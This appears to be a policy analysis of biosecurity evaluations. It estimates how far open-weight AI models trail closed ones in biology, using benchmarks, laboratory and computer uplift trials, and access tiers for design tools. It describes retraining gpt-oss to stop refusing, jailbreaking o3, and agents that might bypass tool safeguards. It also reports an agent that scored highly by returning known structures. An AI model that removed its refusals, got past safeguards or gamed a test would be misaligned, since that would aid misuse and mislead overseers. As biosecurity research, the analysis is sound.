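The experts score far below the models in every row. All 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference on the HPCT, and the weakest scored 48%. Anyone can now download a model that does better on these tests than most specialists, so a comparison with experts no longer distinguishes the models that companies restrict from open-weight models.

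The VCT row is the easiest to misread because its scores come from different sets of questions. It shows GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model released the same month, but Reflection used only the 107 text questions of VCT-v2, a revised version that SecureBio designed to be harder to answer through shortcuts. The other 172 questions need images. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is for a full set with images, so the five-point difference between it and GLM-5.2's 56% comes from two different tests and can't properly be converted into a lag.

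The MBCT allows a fairer comparison because it contains only text. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, scored 56.2%. Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, and Moonshot released its weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. Open-weight models therefore reached GPT-5.5's score about three months after its release.

The open-weight models trail by much more on WCB. None of the 13 had reached GPT-5.5's April score by November, so the lag was already more than six months and still growing. Kimi K3 also scored 20 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading may account for some of this gap, since Reflection used a panel of three open-weight models as graders, but it is unlikely to explain 20 points.

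Two things may explain why WCB differs so much from the others. It tests rarer knowledge, which larger and more expensive models may retain better. It also requires the model to write an explanation rather than judge someone else's statements, and a stuck attacker would normally need the explanation.

On the HPCT, which falls between these cases, Beam's 61% is about four points below GPT-5.5's score, but with roughly 100 questions a difference that size could easily be chance. The top five open-weight models scored within one point of each other, the value of a single question.

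Small differences in score are unreliable even on the longer tests. For a score near 56% on 107 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error but does not remove it. Scores also depend on which version of a model the testers had. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored 53% on WCB. The June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5.

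Reflection has an interest in the outcome too. It argued that Beam adds almost no risk to what other open-weight models already pose, and high scores for its rivals support that argument. I see no sign that it inflated those scores, and it reported its own model in first place on the HPCT. But independent results would be stronger evidence. The joint British and American government evaluation of K3, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber capabilities.

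*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test from outside SecureBio, also finds a substantial gap. It gave eight models 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended, so they could not recall the results. Each model tried the tasks first from its own knowledge, then with the data and analysis tools.

Closed models passed 40% of tasks on average from knowledge alone, and open-weight models passed 26%. With data and tools, the averages were 89% and 70%. These averages depend on which models were tested, and the open-weight group included one rather small model and left out Kimi K3, so comparing the best model in each group is a better guide. GPT-6 Astra passed 51% from knowledge alone and 95% with data and tools. GLM 5.3, the strongest open-weight model with data and tools, passed 27% and 81%.

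GLM 5.3 gained even more from the data than GPT-6 Astra did, so an open-weight model that recalls biology poorly can still do a competent analysis. With data and tools, GLM 5.3 also beat GPT-6 Luna, one of the four closed models. However, there were only 25 tasks, and they involved ordinary biomedical research.

The results do not support a single estimate of how far open-weight models trail in biology. A lag of about three months is plausible for questions on routine laboratory methods, and one of more than six months for specialised questions that need a written answer. A company that justified a decision by saying these models are "four months behind in biology" would be relying on a general figure that happens to fall between the two estimates.

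### What further training can add

Nearly all of these scores are for open-weight models as their developers released them, but a company deciding whether to keep a restriction should consider the strongest version a capable misuser could produce by retraining one.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an adversary could make it in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests and to become as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser. The assumed adversary was technically skilled and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

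OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, since somebody might get the same help by jailbreaking o3. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's four tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

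The retrained gpt-oss clearly outperformed other open-weight models on OpenAI's troubleshooting test. Kimi K2 performed comparably on the tacit-knowledge test, and on a set of long written answers the differences between gpt-oss and R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were within the noise. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to the models people could already download, and this contributed to its decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. The true increase was therefore probably smaller than they measured.

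OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so the study implies a lag of just under four months on SecureBio's tests. But o3 was no longer at the frontier by August. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, and it released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. The study showed that an open-weight model had caught up with a model OpenAI considered below its danger threshold, but it did not measure how far open-weight models trailed the models above that threshold.

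All the models in that comparison are now obsolete, but the method is still useful. Later comparisons, such as Reflection's, mostly skip the extra training, so they may underestimate what a well-funded misuser could get from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The size of the underestimate is uncertain, because part of the gain for gpt-oss came from the model no longer refusing, and current open-weight models seldom refuse the questions on these tests.

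### What biases the estimates

A test is saturated when it is so easy that it can't distinguish the best models, which makes the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller. *BioStudyBench* is nearly saturated when models have data and tools, with three closed models passing between 93% and 95% of the tasks. Reflection ran a ten-item computational design test on which three open-weight models succeeded in every scored attempt, so no closed model could score higher. The VCT still has room for higher scores, as the rise from 52% to 61% between April and November 2026 shows.

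Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, can make the estimated lag too short or too long, because it can raise the scores of both open-weight and closed models. The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that it mostly helps open-weight models, in which case the lags measured on public tests are too short. A model may also guess the right statements from how the question is worded. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the original VCT and on the version meant to resist shortcuts, which is some evidence that its score reflects knowledge of virology. It would be very useful to have both scores for the leading open-weight models.

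Refusals distort the results. A tester can count a refused question as wrong, which understates what a heavily guarded model knows, or leave it out, which inflates the model's score if it refuses the harder questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

The measured lag can depend heavily on how refusals are scored. Opus 4, released in May 2025, refused over half the questions on the MBCT but beat GPT-5.5 on the rest. If its score on those questions counts, the lag at GPT-5.5's level is 14 months instead of three. On WCB, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 56% after SecureBio left out the roughly 16% of questions that it refused. No open-weight model in Reflection's comparison had reached that score by November 2026. If those refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.2's score falls to about 47%, slightly below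 Kimi K3's, and there is no gap.

Judging a restriction requires knowing what the closed model can do when it does not refuse, because a vetted user or a successful jailbreaker can use that ability. The cleanest way to measure it is to test a copy of the model that does not refuse. SecureBio had such a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, along with versions that had various safeguards switched on. With refusals excluded, the four versions on its VCT chart scored between about 59% and 62%, so excluding refusals probably did not distort that result much.

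Testers can also fail to get the best out of a model. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated open-weight models in cybersecurity because it made no special effort to tune them. The same is probably true of quick comparisons in biology. These question-answering tests also leave out most of what an AI agent can do with other software. SecureBio tests this separately, for example with ReproBAIT, in which the model has to rebuild published biological AI tools.

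The true lead of closed developers is longer than the published lags because they have their models for some time before customers do. SecureBio was testing GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. The gap was much longer for o3, which Epoch's data list as first published in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in August 2025, under four months after o3's release but seven and a half months after its announcement.

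The earlier date is better for forecasting when open-weight developers will reach a given level, since it is closer to when somebody first showed that the level was possible. The release date is better for judging a public restriction, which has nothing to block until the public can use the model. Neither date shows when a particular person gains the ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the lag between releases from the time people need to switch. Kimi K3's weights are a download of about 1.56 terabytes, so some people will wait much longer than the published lag.

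## Measuring the gap for biological design models

For many biological design models, there is no lag to measure because developers have already published the strongest tools, or something close to them. A company that puts such a tool behind a trusted-access tier may therefore have nothing to withhold.

RFdiffusion3, for example, generates new protein structures that fit around other molecules, such as a drug or a piece of DNA. David Baker's group at the University of Washington described it in September 2025, and anyone can download its code and weights. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) calls it a landmark method in protein design. If an AI company hosts RFdiffusion3 in a tier open only to vetted scientists, anyone it turns away can download the same model, so the gap between qF and qO is zero for that tool. If the tier also includes a general model that can run the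 tool skilfully, the tier's protective effect comes from that model.

### How many design models are open

Universities produce most published biology models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, and academics tend to favour openness. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) note that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share their data and tools. A group that wants to restrict its model may therefore struggle to publish its work.

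The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most biological AI tools are open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only 23% of the 1,196 biology models it examined, all released since about September 2024. About 58% of the models came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data, while only 3.8% were available solely through the developer's API. The findings probably differ because Epoch AI counted many little-known academic models, whose makers often publish a paper and some code but not the trained weights.

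Missing weights are a weak barrier when the code and data are public because, as Carter and Butchello point out, a technically competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Most of the models in Epoch AI's database are small by modern standards, so the computing power is often affordable. The 23% figure therefore understates how many of these models an outsider could get working.

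A count of all models also gives a minor academic tool the same weight as a dangerous one. The best attempt to separate them is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Toby Webster and colleagues published in September 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to automating experiments, found more than 1,100 tools, and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones to assess in detail. They rated each on how useful its capabilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into one score.

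RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open-source, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Of all 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component.

The 61.5% needs some care because the team scored availability, so a tool may have reached the Red group partly because it was open. The group also has only 13 tools, so reclassifying one would move the share by almost eight percentage points. Even so, anyone could already obtain eight of the tools that worried the assessors most. A new tier could withhold at most the other five, and it might not withhold all of those, since a tool that isn't fully open may still have public code or data.

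The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools appeared within the 18 months before the research, and RAND is now building an observatory to update the assessments continuously.

### How long gated tools stayed ahead

When a developer does restrict a design model, the capability lag is the time until an open-weight replacement appears. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures that proteins form with one another and with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

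Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. At first, outsiders could use it only through a free website that limited daily predictions, excluded commercial work and accepted only a short list of small molecules. A little over six months later, in mid-November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a replacement, Boltz-1, with its weights and training code, under a licence that allows commercial use.

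Boltz-1's developers reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a range of standard tests. It was more useful than AlphaFold 3's website for some purposes, because people could run it as often as their hardware allowed and on small molecules of their choice. But on FoldBench, an independent benchmark from 2025, AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on most tasks, including predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

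The gap could also defensibly be put at four months instead of six, because the start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, four months after AlphaFold 3. Chai-1's licence at first limited the downloadable version to non-commercial work, but that wouldn't matter to somebody planning an attack as it would to a drug company, so four months may be the better estimate for judging security. DeepMind also loosened its own restriction about a week before Boltz-1 appeared, when it began giving AlphaFold 3's weights to academics who applied for them.

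The result was similar for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind demonstrated its accuracy at a prediction contest in November 2020 but did not release the model. In June 2021, Baker's group described RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Both teams had released their models by mid-July, seven and a half months after the contest. As with AlphaFold 3, DeepMind gave up some control at almost the same time as a replacement became available.

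The lag is harder to measure for ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Carter and Butchello report that the company offers the model through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research. Someone blocked from the API can download the smaller version immediately, so the length of any lag depends on whether their task needs the larger one.

These cases are a poor guide to how long a dangerous tool would stay exclusive. Structure predictors learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive and the most widely used training dataset in Epoch AI's database. The AlphaFold papers explained the methods in detail, and thousands of scientists and companies wanted an unrestricted version. A model unusually good at predicting what makes a pathogen more harmful would have fewer legitimate users, so fewer skilled teams would try to copy it. If its developers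 had trained it on unpublished experiments, those teams would also lack the training data.

### Agents that rebuild published tools

Reproducing a design model used to take a lot of expertise. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, which retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch. Their test, ReproBAIT, built jointly by AISI and SecureBio, measures how much of this work a general AI agent can now do alone.

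Each agent gets the training data for a published tool, either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it, and 12 hours on a single mid-range graphics processor. Without internet access, it must write and train a working version of the tool. The testers choose one measure and score the agent's version as a percentage of the published tool's result. A version that scores 100% matches the published tool on that measure but may not be a complete copy.

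The test covers three tools. The first, ProteinMPNN, proposes a protein sequence that should fold into a given shape. The second is a closed-source program for designing small molecules, which the testers do not name because of commercial sensitivity. The third, RFdiffusion3, is by far the most complex, and the test covers only its ability to generate protein structures without any other molecule present. The table shows each agent's best attempt when it had the full paper.

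| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Closed molecular design tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 112.5% | 101.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 94.1% | 99.6% | Invalid: returned known structures |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 97.7% | 100.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 82.4% | 100.1% | 54.7% |

The closed tool is the most relevant to a tier because it is the only one of the three that people cannot download. All four agents, including the two open-weight ones, matched it at an average cost of about $13 per attempt. But the only measure was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, which is an easy target and doesn't show that a molecule would do anything useful in a living body.

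On ProteinMPNN, Kimi K3's best attempt did better than the tool's own training code, which reached 89% when the testers ran it for the same 12 hours. Memory may have helped the agents, an advantage they would not have with a new tool. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and in 17 of 24 attempts an automated check found clear or suggestive signs that the agent was recalling details it had not been given.

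None of the AI agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3 within the 12-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 100% in some attempts by returning known protein structures. Opus 5 scored 60%, but almost all of its designs lacked one of the two common building patterns of natural proteins. The official training code scored 0% in the same 12 hours, so the time limit may have been as much of an obstacle as the agents' ability. RFdiffusion3 is also free to download, so someone who wanted to misuse it would have no reason to rebuild it.

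SecureBio has since run the test on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. This version reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published baselines across the tasks. That suggests substantial progress if the lowest score includes a genuine RFdiffusion3 model. The range alone doesn't show whether it does, because GPT-5.6 Sol's invalid attempts would also have scored high. The public cannot use the version SecureBio tested.

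These results give some experimental support to a concern that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026). Drawing on conversations with experts, the Forum warned that agents might approximate a restricted tool from public papers, documentation, datasets and open-source software, or find another tool that does the same job. Either would weaken a policy that relies on restricting individual tools. The Forum also doubted that safeguards built into a tool would be enough, since an agent might bypass or disable them.

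A general agent can therefore shorten how long a simple restricted tool stays exclusive. If the paper and training data are public, a person with a capable agent might approximate some of the tool's functions in a day instead of waiting six months for an academic team. Developers of closed general models can have them refuse this work, and Claude Fable 5 did refuse the test, but Kimi K3 did not. Refusals by closed models therefore prevent less when the tool is simple than when only the strongest closed agents can rebuild it.

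### Data that others cannot get

Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave every agent the training data. Without it, even a very good agent would have had much less to work with. Epoch AI likewise judges that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does.

Some of the scarcest data belongs to companies. Carter and Butchello note that many drug developers treat their data and the tools they build with it as proprietary. A model trained on years of a company's unpublished experiments could keep its lead for much longer than AlphaFold 3 did, because a rival would have to repeat the laboratory work. Outsiders know little about how large such leads are. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into the models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop for internal use.

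*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately making data about dangerous viruses scarce. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Levels 2 and 3 mostly cover data that links viruses to traits such as how they spread, with Level 2 for viruses that threaten animals and Level 3 for those that threaten people. Level 4 covers data on variants with more dangerous traits than the known natural forms.

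The controls become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights out. Such a model could not become open-weight unless somebody broke the rules or the security failed.

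Early evidence suggests that withholding data works. Bloomfield and colleagues point to ESM3 and Evo 2, which both did worse on virus-related tests when their developers left viral data out of the training set. But researchers have also shown that data exclusions in open models are partly reversible. Leaving hazardous data out of one model therefore gives little lasting protection if others can still obtain that data.

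The proposal can do little about data that is already public, and it mainly targets new data. It also assumes that models need measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to learn the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses replicate and survive. If larger models can learn the rest the same way, the restricted data will matter less and the levels will need revising. The restrictions would also hinder defensive work, which is why the proposal would lift them for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak.

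### NTI's case for tiers, and how it fits the replacement times

Carter and Butchello argue that developers should match access to the risk of each tool. Restricting a risky tool makes illegitimate use less likely and lets the developer monitor use, because the developer keeps control of the model.

Their framework has four risk levels and treats a download differently from use through an API.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
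|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

At level 2, the developer might confirm only an email address and an institution. At level 4, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project. A tool moves to a higher level if it has capabilities useful for misuse, and higher still if its makers trained or tested it on new experimental data, it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or it works across many kinds of organism.

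An API can also widen legitimate access. Many biologists lack the hardware or programming skill to run a downloaded model, and a hosted version removes both obstacles. That benefit doesn't depend on restricting who can use the tool, so it remains even if an open replacement appears soon after.

The security benefit does depend on whether a restricted tool is replaced, but the AlphaFold cases weaken NTI's argument less than they seem to. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 1 tool is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. AlphaFold 3 is quite similar, so under their framework its developer would probably have had no biosecurity reason to restrict it. Its replacement within six months shows that commercial restrictions on such tools are short-lived, but it is weak evidence about the tools NTI most wants to protect.

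The case for restricting downloads is weak at level 2, where the example is a broad model trained on large amounts of varied protein or DNA sequences, without experimental testing. Much of that data is public and comparable models are already free, so a person who fails the email check can usually download something else. The check may still deter casual misuse and leave a record of who downloaded the model. It also costs little, although Carter and Butchello warn that small academic groups may find it hard to maintain.

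The argument is strongest at level 4, where the example is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data. The new data makes the model more worrying but also harder to copy. There is no comparable case from which to measure how long a replacement would take, but it should take longer than it did for AlphaFold 3 if the developer protects the data as well as the weights. If the data were public, the kind of agent that Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested could try to build a replacement, and the developer's checks on users would not apply to that replacement.

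The framework would be more useful if it asked developers to look for freely available substitutes before assigning a level. None of its three listed risk factors covers this. Two models with the same capabilities would face the same checks, even if restricting one would delay a misuser by years and the other has a substitute that anyone can download.

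## Translating a capability gap into real help for a would-be attacker

If an open-weight model scores ten points below a closed one on a virology test, an attacker who has to use it is not ten points less likely to succeed, because good advice is only part of what an attack needs. Someone also has to obtain materials and equipment, handle them competently, and work out why experiments fail, and a model can do very little of this work beyond advising on it.

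Some invented numbers show how this shrinks a lead in advice. Suppose an attack needs a sound plan, the right materials and successful laboratory work. With the best open-weight model, a person has a 60% chance of making the plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work, so the chance of doing all three is 1.2%. If a frontier model raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the chance of doing all three rises to 1.8%. The 30-point lead in planning adds only 0.6 points to the chance of success, which is qF − qO in the formula. Raising the chance of successful laboratory work from 10% to 15% instead would have the same effect, so it matters a great deal which stage a model helps with.

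Question-and-answer tests can't show this. It takes trials in which people attempt a task, some with a model and some without.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes eight weeks of work by 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

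Each participant worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks included measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

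But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Most of the other results were better for the model group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 8.7%, or about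 two more successes per hundred people.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may gain little from asking more questions.

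A real attacker would have a harder time than these participants, who had a working laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project. The trial therefore probably overstates how often novices would succeed, with or without a model. It can't show how much models help people obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Automation might make hands-on skill less of an obstacle. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* includes a small June 2025 experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote code for a laboratory robot to perform a routine DNA assembly. A human assistant passed on photographs and error messages, and all three runs worked. An attacker would still need the robot and supplies, and assembly is one of many steps. SecureBio cautions that its tests leave out many technical and logistical barriers.

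### Novices at a computer

Models help novices much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks, including SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the coding and longer design tasks, each in only one condition and usually on one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

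With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, slightly more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22%. On the HPCT, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, also above the experts' score. On the MBCT, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts.

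The novices also left much of the models' knowledge unused. The best model working alone scored 49% on the MBCT, almost twice the score of the novices who used models.

The models gave no advantage on one long design task, where average scores were 58% without them and 53% with them. Both groups started with the published paper that explained the method, so perhaps much of a model's value on such a task lies in finding the right paper. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version. The results for the written questions come from just ten people.

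### How the trial models compare with today's downloads

Participants in both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory trial added GPT-5 for its last two weeks. These were frontier models in mid-2025, but anyone can now download models that do better on the same knowledge tests. Kimi K3 scored ten points higher on the MBCT than the best model in the computer study. The models in that study averaged 41% on the HPCT by themselves, and every open-weight model that Reflection tested scored higher.

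A novice with a good open-weight model therefore probably has at least as much help as the participants had. However, 60% of the model users in the laboratory trial uploaded images, and the best open-weight VCT result covers only text questions.

The trials compared the frontier with the internet in 2025, but they are now better read as rough estimates of qO − q0, the help a downloadable model gives beyond web search. They contain almost no information about qF − qO, the frontier's lead over that model. Measuring that lead would require giving one group a frontier model and another a strong open-weight model, which neither trial did.

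If success stayed as rare as it was at Active Site, such a trial would also need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 8.7%. A trial that counted intermediate steps or critical errors could be much smaller.

### The developers' own trials

Anthropic's trials use newer models and people with far more training. The company reports the trials in system cards, which it publishes with each major model. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure within 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards off. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

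Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and plans written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but every plan had critical errors, and the best had two. The difference between the two models is less certain. An earlier group averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, so differences of about one error may come from the people in each group or the conditions. For example, the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

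This trial comes closest of these trials to measuring what a blocked person would lose by using a weaker model. But its weaker models are closed, and it ends with a written plan. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect plan and carrying it out in the laboratory.

For Mythos 5, which followed a few months later, Anthropic had five teams plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high help at most stages and the least with acquisition and production, where novices are likely to struggle most. On scrutiny, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison team without the model, so the reported help reflects the teams' own impressions. Such impressions can be wrong. In the Active Site trial, people with models came to think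 them less useful over the eight weeks, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

In a defensive exercise, six biologists each teamed up with an expert in using language models and spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

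When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Every team in both exercises had a frontier model, so the results suggest that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least in planning. They don't show whether GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would have done the same.

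### Anthropic's claim about Fable 5

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. In the announcement, Anthropic did not name any trial or any other model that it compared with Fable 5.

The published assessments are in the system card for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. In the biology tests, Anthropic compared it mainly with earlier Claude models and human experts, and on one narrow prediction task it used a freely available protein model for comparison. A separate chemistry trial had a comparison group of three chemists who had only the internet. None of the comparisons included an open-weight language model.

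Anthropic's conclusions in the card are also more cautious. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it applies safeguards as though the model could. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic concludes that the model can't replace most world-class experts but could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances.

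The baseline is a further problem. Anthropic explained in the Mythos Preview card that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. It doesn't repeat this in the biology section of the Mythos 5 card, but if it kept the same baseline, its tests show what AI has added since 2023. They can't show whether a malicious actor had an equally good alternative in August 2026. The scale Anthropic's experts use to rate its models has a similar limitation. The lowest score means that a model provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so a downloadable model could also earn a high score.

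The knowledge tests also don't establish that Fable 5 is unique. Anthropic later reported VCT scores of 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5, Fable 5's fallback. On the older version of the test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Any large difference between these two models must lie in longer and less structured work.

The capability gap may well translate into a gap in real help. The crop exercise suggests this, and closed models were clearly ahead of open-weight ones on WCB and *BioStudyBench*. Anthropic was also writing about sophisticated actors, including state weapons programmes, so the weak results for novices don't contradict its claim. That claim is plausible, but the published tests support the narrower claim that Fable 5 gives trained people more help than the internet or most earlier Claude models do.

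Anthropic could test the broader claim directly by comparing its models with open-weight ones on biology tasks, as it did on simulated intelligence and conventional-weapons tasks. In those tests, the open-weight models typically performed between Anthropic's Sonnet and Mythos classes. A biology comparison would need regular updates. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3's weights only 11 days before the August statement, after Anthropic had finished testing Fable 5 for launch.

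Outside checks would also help, and claims that a model is uniquely dangerous need them as much as claims that it isn't. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this later model probably can't replace scarce weapons expertise. But it notes that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

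### A fixed threshold or graded help

We could measure Fable 5's lead precisely and still not know how much danger it adds. There may be a fixed threshold, where people fail without advice of a certain quality and gain little from anything better. Or help may be graded, with each improvement in a model making success a bit more likely. The table compares these possibilities for one kind of attacker, using invented chances of success, with web search alone set at 1% in every case.

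| How help turns into danger | Chance with an open-weight model | Chance with a frontier model | What the block takes from someone who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that both models have passed | 4% | 4% | Nothing |
| Threshold that only the frontier model has passed | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Threshold that neither model has passed | 1% | 1% | Nothing |
| Graded help | 3% | 4% | 1 point |

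The laboratory trial is a good reason not to treat experts' test scores as the threshold. Its participants had models that beat experts on tests, and about 95% of them still didn't complete the central tasks. People who argue that open-weight models have made blocks pointless often rely on the first case above. They reason that a better model adds nothing because anyone can already download one that outscores expert virologists, which treats the experts' score as the threshold.

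Those models may not have been capable enough to give a novice the help they needed. If so, a later frontier model could be the first that is, and the block would protect most in the months before an open-weight model caught up. Or novices may have lacked something that written advice can't supply, such as hands-on lab practice. Then the extra knowledge in a frontier model would help them little, as would the same knowledge in an open-weight model.

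thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk assessment that Anthropic published in August 2026, takes a view close to the threshold model. An increase like the 1.42-fold estimate from the laboratory trial is not a great worry on this view. The danger comes from a tenfold acceleration or, above all, from people becoming able to do things that they previously couldn't do at all. thezvi adds that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so that a single conversation could make a big difference.

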